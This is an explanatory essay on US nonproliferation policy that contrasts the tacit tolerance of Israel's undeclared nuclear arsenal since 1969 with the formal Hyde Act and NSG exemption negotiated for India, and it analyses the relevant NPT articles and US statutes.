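# Tacit Tolerance and Formal Exemption for States Outside the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty

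## What rules do Israel and India stand outside, and what are the two ways of accommodating them?

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In force since 1970, it recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and bars all its other parties from acquiring such weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan, the holdout states, never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea also has nuclear weapons but is not a holdout, because it joined the treaty and then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

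The United States has accommodated two of the holdouts. It reached an understanding with Israel in 1969 and stopped asking about Israel's nuclear weapons. It negotiated a written exemption for India through the Hyde Act, a US law of December 2006, and a September 6, 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the group of exporting states that sets common guidelines for nuclear trade. Neither arrangement changed the text of the NPT. They mostly bypassed trade and aid rules that governments, above all the US government, had adopted to supplement the treaty.

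### The bargain and the cutoff date

Five of the treaty's eleven articles set out the bargain, and the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) provides the full text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", which also rules out explosives described as peaceful. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

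In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes this as a bargain in which most states give up the weapons option in exchange for peaceful nuclear cooperation, and the five nuclear-armed parties commit to disarm eventually. India is outside the treaty and has made neither commitment.

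The treaty separates its two classes of member by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. India first exploded one in 1974. Israel has never openly tested a device, and even if it had built one by the end of 1966, that alone would not have qualified it. Either country could still join, but only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

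Moving the date would take an amendment under Article VIII. That needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so several dozen governments could each veto it. The parties have trouble agreeing even on much smaller matters. Their review conference of May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022, as Goodman (2026) recounts in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

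A treaty binds only the states that join it. India abstained from the 1968 UN General Assembly vote on the NPT, according to the IAEA's record, and never signed the treaty. *The India Nuclear Deal* (Squassoni, 2007) argues that treating Iran and India differently was not hypocrisy, because Iran signed and cheated, while India "has not violated any agreement". That is right about the NPT but perhaps too generous about other agreements, since India's 1974 device used nuclear imports that its suppliers had meant for peaceful purposes.

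The treaty does affect the holdouts indirectly. It treats India and Israel as non-nuclear-weapon states, regardless of any nuclear weapons they hold, so Article I forbids the United States to help either of them make bombs. Any accommodation has to comply with that ban, or at least arguably comply.

### Safeguards and the suppliers' club

The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes the three kinds of safeguards agreement the agency applies. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT accept comprehensive, or full-scope, safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country or under its control. By May 2023, 182 states had concluded such agreements. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer some facilities, and the agency chooses which of these to safeguard. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, under which inspectors check only the material and plants on an agreed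 list. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the listed items in all three countries had stayed in peaceful use. This finding does not cover unlisted facilities, which the inspectors do not check under these agreements.

Until the 1990s, many suppliers sold nuclear goods to states with only this partial coverage. Article III of the NPT forbids parties to sell nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards, but exporters could read it as requiring safeguards only on the shipment, not on the buyer's whole program. The article also did not cover technology as such, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. A working group of exporters led by the Swiss academic Claude Zangger also omitted technology from its list of goods that should trigger safeguards. France, which had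 refused to sign the NPT, did not take part in the group.

In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium that a reactor sold by Canada had helped produce. The United States responded by bringing the main nuclear exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It needed France, because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. To avoid isolating France over full-scope safeguards, the group at first worked on what the National Security Archive calls a "lowest common denominator" basis. The founders also worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel meant to keep them down, as many later did.

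The group published its first guidelines in 1978 but added the full-scope condition only in 1992, shortly after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), records that members meeting in Warsaw that year agreed to require IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in a buyer's current and future activities. The condition applies to reactors, fuel, and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield bomb material. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains that for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, safeguards on the particular facility are enough. Members also kept exceptions for safety assistance and for contracts that predated the rule.

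The NPT's parties then endorsed the suppliers' condition in 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely, and again in 2000. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG* presents the 1995 vote as a sign of international conviction. The US ambassador to the 2000 conference said that some people had wondered about relaxing the condition for India and Pakistan, but that the "answer from NPT parties is clearly no." In 2008, the NSG relaxed it for India at the request of the United States.

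### The American statutes

US law adopted the full-scope safeguards condition fourteen years before the NSG did. The statutes have different triggers, and the differences considerably affect which program a president can quietly overlook.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the United States to have an agreement with a country, known as a "123 agreement", before major US nuclear exports to it. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine terms the agreement must contain. One requires full-scope safeguards if the partner is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Another gives the United States the right to demand its goods back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. A third requires American approval before the partner reprocesses or enriches supplied material.

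An ordinary agreement for power reactors takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it within sixty days of session. The president may exempt a partner from any of the nine terms in section 123, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes for it, so the exemption has to be made in public.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 10, 1978 tightened these rules and added more. Section 128, also in Title 42, bars exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. Congress phased in the ban over about two years. It applies without any finding that the buyer did anything wrong. The president can allow a sale, subject to review by Congress, by determining that refusing it would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger US security.

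Section 129 looks at conduct instead. It stops nuclear exports if the president finds that a non-nuclear-weapon state has, at any time after March 10, 1978:

- detonated a nuclear device;
- ended IAEA safeguards or materially violated them;
- done nuclear work of direct significance for making a bomb, without sufficient progress toward stopping.

India's 1974 test fell before that date. Its tests of 1998 did not.

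Two further laws, named after the senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn and now part of the Arms Export Control Act, concern aid more than trade. The Symington amendment, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, cuts off economic and military aid to a country if the president determines that it has delivered or received enrichment equipment, material or technology on or after August 4, 1977. A transfer is exempt if the two sides first agreed to multilateral management, where available, and the recipient accepted safeguards on all its nuclear fuel and facilities. To waive the cutoff, the president must certify that ending aid would gravely harm vital US interests and that the country has given "reliable assurances" that it will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. It is hard to see how a president could certify the second point for a country that already has them.

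The Glenn amendment applies the same kind of cutoff to reprocessing transfers since August 1977, and to countries that since August 1985 have illegally exported, or tried to export, American goods for use in a bomb. Its harsher half, which dates from 1994, applies when the president determines that a non-nuclear-weapon state has received or detonated a nuclear device, or has sought and received important design information or components for one. It also covers countries that supply these things. The president must then end most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit, oppose loans from international lenders, bar American banks from lending to that government, and restrict some exports. After a test, the president can delay these sanctions by at most thirty days of congressional session, and waiving them requires a joint resolution of Congress. Title 22 uses the definition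 of a non-nuclear-weapon state from Article IX of the NPT, so the 1967 cutoff date applies here as well. In October 1999, seventeen months after the Indian and Pakistani tests, Congress passed a separate law that let the president waive both amendments for those two countries, so written exceptions for India began well before the Hyde Act.

Neither amendment cuts off aid simply because a country has nuclear weapons. A country that had its equipment before August 1977, avoids the listed purchases afterwards and never tests can keep an arsenal and still receive American aid. Both amendments also depend on a presidential determination, so aid can continue if the president does not investigate. Section 128 has no such gap, and official silence is not enough by itself to allow exports of American reactors.

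### Tacit tolerance and formal exemption

Under tacit tolerance, another power neither acknowledges nor challenges a state's nuclear program, and changes no rule for it. A formal exemption requires governments to change laws or guidelines so that a named state may have what the general rule denies it.

| | Tacit tolerance (Israel) | Formal exemption (India) |
|---|---|---|
| Public words | Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, a practice known as opacity, and Washington does not press it | India declares its weapons, and American officials acknowledge them |
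| Written rules | No rule changes | The Hyde Act, a 123 agreement and the NSG's 2008 decision (the NSG waiver) all name India |
| Consent | The leaders of two governments | India's government, the US Congress, the IAEA's board and every NSG member |
| What the holdout gives | Restraint: no announcement and no open test | Listed commitments, among them safeguards on civil facilities and a continued moratorium on testing |

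India remained outside the treaty's category of nuclear-weapon states even after the United States acknowledged its weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, telling reporters in March 2006 that "India is a nuclear weapons power". A month later, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress in writing that the United States did not recognize India as a nuclear weapon state. The exemption gave India much of the trade that goes with that status without granting the status itself.

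The row on consent probably matters most for what follows. Because the NSG acts by consensus, any member could have blocked India's exemption or insisted on conditions, and several tried to add some. In Israel's case, nobody outside the two governments involved had a comparable chance.

### Measuring the damage

The treaty and the statutes are backed by a looser nonproliferation norm, the shared expectation that no more states will acquire nuclear weapons and that others will not help them do so. If an accommodation hurts that norm, the harm should show in at least one of four places.

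Other states may seek weapons or leave the treaty. Departures are easy to see, since Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. Motives are much harder to determine, because a government that wants the bomb usually fears a particular enemy, and its complaints about American favoritism may be sincere or a pretext.

Parties may also stay in the treaty but refuse to take on more obligations. Inspections have tightened since the 1990s largely because states volunteered for measures such as the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. The Congressional Research Service warned that states might accept fewer such sacrifices if they saw the India deal as a breach of faith. Squassoni thought the deal's big flaw was that Washington was asking treaty members to forgo enrichment and reprocessing while accepting India as a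 legitimate reprocessing state.

An exception may lead suppliers to drop their restraint. The NSG's guidelines work only if each exporter passes up sales it could make, and one exception gives the next seller an argument for another. The obvious worry in 2008 was that China could cite India's case to justify selling reactors to Pakistan.

The written rule itself may also change. This is the easiest of the four effects to check, and it lasts, because officials can resume enforcing a neglected rule whenever they choose but need a new negotiation to restore one they have rewritten. Tacit tolerance by definition leaves the text alone, so it is almost certain to do well on this measure, but that matters little if the silence also pushed Israel's neighbors toward nuclear weapons.

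## How did American silence about Israel's bomb begin, and how is it kept up?

The American understanding with Israel has never been made public and may never have been written down. Historians reconstruct it from memos that American officials wrote before and after a private meeting between President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir on September 26, 1969. Avner Cohen and William Burr have done much of this work, using papers that the US government has declassified piecemeal. They know a good deal about the argument inside Nixon's administration but very little about the meeting that settled it.

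### The Phantom sale and the word "introduce"

Israel secretly began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. When American diplomats flew over the site in 1960 and asked what it was, their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory, according to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). US intelligence had worked out the truth by that December. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations then arranged for American teams to visit Dimona about once a year. The visitors never found the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. The Israelis walled off the elevator to it before each visit, according to a 2024 Israeli documentary that CNN cites.

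*Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) dates Israel's arrival at the nuclear threshold to late 1966, when Israel decided not to test. In January 1968, the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started a weapons program, and the department's officials did not change their minds until that autumn.

In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Warnke tried and failed to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT. He could get only the pledge Israel had been repeating since 1965, that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. He asked what "introduce" meant. Rabin replied that, in his personal view, a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing them or publicly acknowledging them. Warnke held that having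 all the physical parts of a weapon was enough.

The two sides never settled the point. President Johnson told Warnke to drop it, and each government reserved its own interpretation in the letters that closed the sale (Burr and Cohen 2014). Warnke told Cohen years later that Rabin's answer had made him realize Israel already had the bomb.

Israel would break its pledge under Warnke's reading by assembling a single weapon, or even by holding the parts for one, whereas Rabin's reading would let it keep hundreds. The vagueness suited both governments. If an American president had openly accepted Rabin's reading, people would have asked why Israel needed the distinction. If the president had insisted on Warnke's, he would have had to find out whether Israel had broken the pledge. The pledge remains Israel's official position, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions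 over Dimona construction* noted in November 2026.

### The policy study and the fight over the jets

Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. Morton Halperin, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls lobbying Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to support ratification. Kissinger replied that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. The administration decided to ratify, but its directive of February 5, which appears in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), ruled out any plan to press other countries to sign.

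The Pentagon still wanted pressure, at least on Israel. Warnke, who had stayed on for a few weeks, urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a sustained effort to stop the Israeli program, and Laird repeatedly asked for a meeting of senior officials. Kissinger responded in April with National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40), which ordered the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to report on the program and set out options. This put the question under his control. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the Dimona visits. Cohen and Burr think Nixon probably distrusted the heads of both, though they have no document showing why the agencies were excluded.

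The agencies replied at the end of May. They agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of producing weapons, but disagreed about how hard to push. The State Department wanted to start with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to be tough from the start. The most obvious way to apply pressure was to withhold the Phantoms, which Israel had bought but not yet received. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's top official for the Middle East, doubted that this would work. He expected serious pressure to become public and cause a political uproar at home, and he thought half measures with arms deliveries would be "futile and probably counterproductive."

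A small review group under Kissinger took up the question on June 26. The CIA's representative reported that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Even David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense and among the firmest advocates of pressure, said that if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program." Packard warned Laird on July 14 that without pressure the United States would be drawn into "a conspiracy with Israel" that left matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands.

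The best-known document is a memo from Kissinger to Nixon that summer. The Washington Times (2009) dates it July 7, but Burr and Cohen describe it as undated, with enclosures from July 19. They found nothing to show whether it was a draft or whether Nixon read it. Kissinger wrote that the United States would ideally like to stop Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, but that its minimum aim might be just to keep Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact." He thought public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession, because an Israeli announcement or test could lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee.

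Kissinger was still weighing a tougher course in the memo, though people often quote it as if it were the policy. He thought the United States might still be able to use the jets to get Israel to sign the NPT and agree that "introduction" meant physical possession. Oddly, he proposed to persuade Israel by pointing out that the treaty had so many loopholes that Israel could sign it and continue weapons research.

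Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969* reports that in the same memo he also saw the difficulty with using the jets to put pressure on Israel. If Washington withheld planes it had agreed to sell, it would have to explain why, and the explanation would make Israel's weapons public. Nearly any other penalty would raise the same problem, so by choosing secrecy the United States gave up much of its leverage.

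Nixon had by then probably made up his mind. On July 16 Kissinger told Elliot Richardson, the number two at the State Department, that the president was "leery" of using the Phantoms. Richardson and Packard saw Rabin on July 29 anyway. Richardson read a stern statement and asked three things:

- what Israel had decided about the NPT;
- whether "non-introduction" meant that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons;
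- whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile for three years.

Rabin answered none of them. He said Israel was still studying the treaty and pointed to the Dimona visits as proof that everything was working as agreed. When Richardson asked again in late August, Rabin cited the coming Israeli election, and the matter passed to Meir.

### September 26, 1969

Before Nixon met Meir, State Department officials told him that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb." They still advised him to ask her for a promise not to possess one. One of their worries, they wrote, was that most of the world would hold the United States responsible, however unfairly, if Israel became known as a nuclear power.

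Nixon met Meir alone while Kissinger was in another meeting with Rabin and the secretary of state. Nobody has found a record of the conversation in either country's archives. Nixon told the US ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when a staff member passed the request for it to Kissinger, he wrote "have never seen" across the top. Meir refused for the rest of her life to say what Nixon had told her.

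The later paper trail supports some parts of the understanding much better than others.

| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nixon asked for no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and no test program | Kissinger's later memos to Nixon, so secondhand |
| Israel would "not become a nuclear power", and would deploy no strategic missiles until at least 1972 | Rabin's answers, as Kissinger reported them on October 7, 1969 |
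| Israel would not sign the NPT | Rabin's statement to Kissinger on February 23, 1970, which invoked the Nixon–Meir talk |
| Washington would stop pressing Israel | Kissinger's advice to stand down, and what happened next; no written American promise has surfaced |
| Israel would make no announcement | Inference from Nixon's request, from Rabin's definition and from how Israel has behaved since |
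| Meir told Nixon that Israel had a weapons capability | Cohen and Burr's informed guess; Nixon said in 1992 that he had known for certain, but would not name his source |

Israel's answer about not becoming a nuclear power puzzled Kissinger. He asked Rabin how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that the Israelis "prefer" their wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the wording because it sounded roughly like Article II of the NPT. Rabin then formally told Richardson that "introduction" meant the transformation of a non-nuclear-weapons country into a nuclear-weapons country. In November Kissinger told Nixon that Washington could now claim, for the record, an assurance that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defined it, which would supply "a rationale for standing down."

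The rationale was weak, because the treaty's 1967 cutoff made Israel a non-nuclear-weapon state however many bombs it built. The assurance would have meant something only if Israel also accepted Article II's ban on making nuclear weapons, and Rabin had rejected any wording that touched on possession. Kissinger had asked Rabin about this and got no answer, so he presumably knew the assurance meant little. But it gave the officials who wanted to pressure Israel a written explanation.

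In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT." He also wanted an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger wrote that he had been noncommittal and had promised to pass the message to the president.

The visits to Dimona also ended without an announcement. The last team went in July 1969 and reported that Israeli restrictions had made a full examination impossible. Its members also complained that their own government would not support a real inspection. After Rabin's February message, the White House decided to end the visits but did not tell the officials who normally arranged them. In June 1970, a man on the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the matter off the review group's agenda for fear of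 being outvoted. Ending the visits made sense if secrecy was the goal. They gave false comfort when they found nothing, as Rabin had shown by citing them, and any discovery would have forced Washington to respond.

### The terms, and who keeps them

Under the arrangement, Israel does not conduct an acknowledged test, declare its weapons or otherwise put them on display. The United States does not press Israel to sign the NPT, ask to inspect Dimona, make arms sales conditional on either, or say publicly what it believes about the arsenal. Cohen and Burr call this "don't ask, don't tell." They argue that a tentative understanding between Nixon and Meir in 1969 hardened into this code of conduct over the years. Israel has kept strictly to its part. According to Cohen and Burr, it avoided any public display of a nuclear capability even in the worst days of the 1973 war.

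Maintaining the silence requires action by the United States. "Israel alone could not have maintained this policy over decades without the United States," Cohen said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2026). No law or treaty records the American commitment, so each new president has to be brought into it, and Israel has apparently sought written assurances. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Trump had each signed a secret letter on the subject. By his account, Israeli officials read the letters as promises not to press Israel to give up its weapons while it faced existential threats. Neither government has published the letters, so it is impossible to check whether the American signers understood them the same way. The two governments had also interpreted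 the word "introduce" differently.

### Silence against the evidence

Washington has kept quiet despite a series of disclosures, the first of which was its own. In 1974 the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that "Israel already has produced nuclear weapons," in a Top Secret estimate that the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro (2026) quotes in a letter to the secretary of state. When a congressman asked the State Department the following year what it knew, officials debated whether to be as definite as the CIA and chose to be vaguer. They wrote that a definite statement, if leaked, would "have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among allies.

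That phrase explains a lot about how the silence works. The government can tolerate anyone believing that Israel has nuclear weapons, and any number of newspaper stories about them, but other governments would have to respond to an official American statement. Kissinger was trying to avoid the same thing in 1969.

On September 22, 1979, the US satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light between Africa and Antarctica, the kind of signal a nuclear explosion produces. US intelligence took it for an Israeli test with South African logistical help, according to American researchers cited in Dilawar's *The Only Mystery About Israel’s Nukes Is When They Might Be Used*. A National Security Council memo from a month later, which NTI lists among its sources on Israel, was titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event." But a panel appointed by President Carter thought the flash was probably not a nuclear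 explosion, and experts still disagree. The question mattered to the understanding because Nixon had asked Israel not to conduct a test. If Israel did test, it chose a place remote enough for Washington to say it was not sure.

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, left less room for doubt in 1986, when he gave the *Sunday Times* of London a detailed account of the weapons program, with photographs of weapon components. The lawmakers who signed the 2026 letter wrote that nobody had credibly refuted him. His disclosures did not change official practice in Israel or the United States.

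Individuals have slipped since then and referred to Israel's weapons in public. Robert Gates, at his confirmation hearing for defense secretary in December 2006, listed "the Israelis to the west" among the nuclear powers around Iran. Six days later Prime Minister Ehud Olmert told a German broadcaster that Iran wanted nuclear weapons "as America, France, Israel, Russia" have them. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites reports of similar remarks by former president Jimmy Carter and former secretary of state Colin Powell. None of these remarks became policy. Gates was still a nominee, Carter and Powell had left office, and Olmert's phrase was vague enough to explain away.

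Classification rules reinforce the habit of silence among serving officials. An Energy Department bulletin of September 2012, known as WNP-136, gives guidance on releasing information about the "potential" for an Israeli nuclear capability. The department released it under the Freedom of Information Act with nearly all of the text blacked out, so outsiders know that a rule exists but not what it forbids. An official with a security clearance may lose their job for a statement that any newspaper can print.

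### The answers of 2026

The silence became harder to defend after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, because American forces were now fighting beside an undeclared nuclear power. At a House hearing on March 25, Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, about Israel's nuclear capability. DiNanno said he could not comment and would "have to refer you to the Israelis on that" (DeCamp, 2026, *US Arms Control Official Refuses To Comment*).

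Castro and 29 colleagues then put their questions in a letter, and on June 1 the State Department again referred them to the government of Israel. In *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, Castro called that reply "bizarre." The referral produces no answer because Israel's policy is not to give one. When CNN asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about the subject later in the year, the embassy passed the question to the prime minister's office, which did not respond.

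Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more forthcoming at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on June 3. (Rev's transcript, *Rubio Testifies Before Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, has the wrong chamber in its title.) When Castro asked whether Israel had nuclear weapons, Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do," but that Israel had never acknowledged it and that "as a feature of our foreign policy" the United States did not discuss it that way either. He suggested that Castro would get a fuller answer in a classified setting.

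CNN called Rubio's statement perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat, though it was frank mainly about the policy. He attributed the belief that Israel has nuclear weapons to the world at large and gave no American judgment, so an Arab or Iranian diplomat still could not cite him as confirming the arsenal. His offer of a classified briefing suggests that the government has such a judgment. By November the State Department had returned to its stock line that it does not comment on "specific platforms and postures." Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, hinted more freely, mentioning in a July speech a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the country's atomic energy commission.

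Neither government will describe Israel's arsenal, so outsiders have to estimate it. Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists put it at about 90 warheads in a study of November 10, 2026, the same as in 2021. According to Israel National News' summary of their work, *Study* (2026), Israel had produced an estimated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by early 2025, enough in theory for 160 to 250 warheads. The researchers think that Israel keeps some of the plutonium in reserve, and that the number of missiles and aircraft able to carry warheads limits how many it needs. They put the number of Jericho missiles at up to 50.

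DeCamp reports that other published estimates range from 70 to 400 warheads. The researchers also found the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, including a round structure about as wide as the existing reactor, but could not determine its purpose from satellite images. IAEA inspectors cannot settle the question either, because Dimona is not among the facilities Israel has opened to them.

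### Would acknowledgment make aid illegal?

A common explanation for the silence is that acknowledging Israel's bomb would have legal consequences for American military aid. DeCamp writes that ambiguity has let presidents give Israel this aid without worrying about the Symington amendment. CNN says more cautiously that openness might trigger sanctions or an arms embargo. Nearly $4 billion in military aid is at stake, although President Trump said in early November 2026 that the United States might end it anyway, because Israel no longer needs it.

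The statutes only weakly support this explanation. The Symington amendment covers only enrichment transfers since August 1977. Israel had its first device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive, and its known route to the bomb was plutonium from Dimona. Weapons-grade uranium went missing from a plant in Pennsylvania, and some US intelligence officials believed that it went to Israel, but the loss was discovered in about 1965. An Israeli or American announcement that the weapons exist would not prove that Israel had bought or sold enrichment technology after August 1977.

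The Glenn amendment's rule on reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel, has the same starting date, and Israel had enough plutonium for a bomb a decade earlier. The amendment's harsher sanctions apply only to acts after the 1994 law took effect, so proof that Israel caused the 1979 flash would not trigger them. Making warheads at home from domestic plutonium would not trigger them either, but a new test would.

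Trade in reactors and fuel would hardly change. Section 128 of the Atomic Energy Act already blocks most of it because Israel lacks full-scope safeguards. A finding that the Vela flash was an Israeli test would fall under section 129, which penalizes a test by halting the same kind of exports.

India's experience supports the same conclusion. Washington imposed sanctions on India in 1998 because of a series of test explosions, and it never had to pretend that India lacked nuclear weapons in order to send aid afterward.

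Acknowledgment would carry some legal risk, mostly because it would invite questions. An arsenal that has lasted for nearly sixty years needs parts and equipment, and Israel may have bought some of them abroad after one of the cutoff dates. The Glenn amendment, for example, would cover any illegal export of American goods since August 1985 for use in a bomb. Members of Congress could demand that the administration look into such purchases, and a president who had just confirmed the arsenal would find it awkward to refuse. But aid would still stop only if the president made a formal determination. Castro and his colleagues offered to legislate "if" disclosure turned out to implicate the nonproliferation laws, and did not claim that it would.

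## How was India's exemption negotiated, and what does it permit?

India's exemption took more than three years to negotiate, and almost all of the record is public. The process began with a promise between two leaders in 2005, followed by an Indian plan, an American law, a trade agreement, a safeguards agreement, a decision by the suppliers and a second American law. At nearly every stage, somebody tried to add conditions. India accepted some but fought hard against any clause that would automatically end nuclear trade if it tested another weapon.

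### The promise of July 2005

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh met in Washington on July 18, 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush undertook to ask Congress to "adjust U.S. laws and policies" and to work with allies to "adjust international regimes," so that India could have full civil nuclear trade. Singh undertook that India would:

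- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and voluntarily put them under safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian facilities;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear testing;
- work with the United States toward a treaty ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that go into bombs;
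- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
- bring its export controls into line with those of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles.

Only the first two were really new. Eight months later the Indian government listed the others among commitments it had already fulfilled.

The statement abruptly reversed US policy. In February 2001 the Bush administration had called on Russia to cancel a sale of fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur, and Russia suspended deliveries in 2004 under continuing pressure. Bush was now promising to help India get fuel for the same reactors. Very few officials had taken part. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*, the British, French, German and Japanese governments got a phone call the day after the announcement, although each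 of them could block the plan in the NSG.

Singh told the Indian parliament that India would put facilities under safeguards only after other governments had lifted all their restrictions, but Burns, the State Department official, expected India to move first. The actual sequence was closer to what Singh described. India negotiated its safeguards agreement before the NSG and Congress voted but did not sign it until February 2009. It gave the IAEA its first list of facilities that October.

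### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

In March 2006, India published its separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). India offered to accept safeguards by 2014 on 14 of the 22 conventional power reactors then running or under construction. Four of these already had safeguards, and two that Russia was building would have had them anyway, so the plan added eight. The plan would raise the safeguarded share of India's conventional nuclear capacity from 19 to 65 percent.

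The other eight power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did India's enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing and its two fast breeder reactors, which make more bomb-usable material than they burn. India agreed to close CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied research reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, and did so at the end of 2010. It also declared civilian nine research institutes described in the plan as "safeguards-irrelevant," including a mathematics institute and a cancer hospital.

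India alone decided what counted as civilian. The ministry explained that the weapons program had grown out of the power program and was still embedded in it. It therefore did not classify as civilian any plant in a larger "hub of strategic significance," even one that did no military work. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether this amounted to a separation, since the reactors on the military side would keep supplying electricity to the public grid.

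India promised to safeguard all its future civilian reactors but kept the sole right to decide which ones were civilian. It has an incentive to declare more of them civilian, because a plant can receive foreign fuel or equipment only if it is under safeguards. In *NSG Waiver for India*, Srivastava (2008) expected this incentive to put about 90 percent of Indian facilities under safeguards. That figure depends on India building its new reactors as civilian ones, which the plan does not require.

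### What the Hyde Act waived

Several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act blocked U.S. nuclear cooperation with India. The *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* let the president waive most of them. The House passed its version by 359 votes to 68 and the Senate by 85 to 12, and Bush signed the act on December 18, 2006.

| Rule in the Atomic Energy Act | Treatment of India under the Hyde Act |
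|---|---|
| Section 123: a trade agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must require full-scope safeguards | The president may exempt the agreement with India |
| Section 128: no major nuclear exports without full-scope safeguards | The president may waive it |
| Section 129: exports stop if the buyer is doing work of direct significance for making bombs | The president may waive it, with no end date |
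| Section 129: exports stop if the buyer has tested since March 1978 | The president may waive it for acts before July 18, 2005, which covers the 1998 tests |
| Section 129: exports stop if the buyer tests in future | No waiver under the Hyde Act |

The waiver for weapons production helped India most, because it let India import American reactors and fuel while continuing to make nuclear weapons. The waiver for the 1998 tests covered only past conduct. The act still forbids any cooperation that would help India make weapons, as Article I of the NPT requires.

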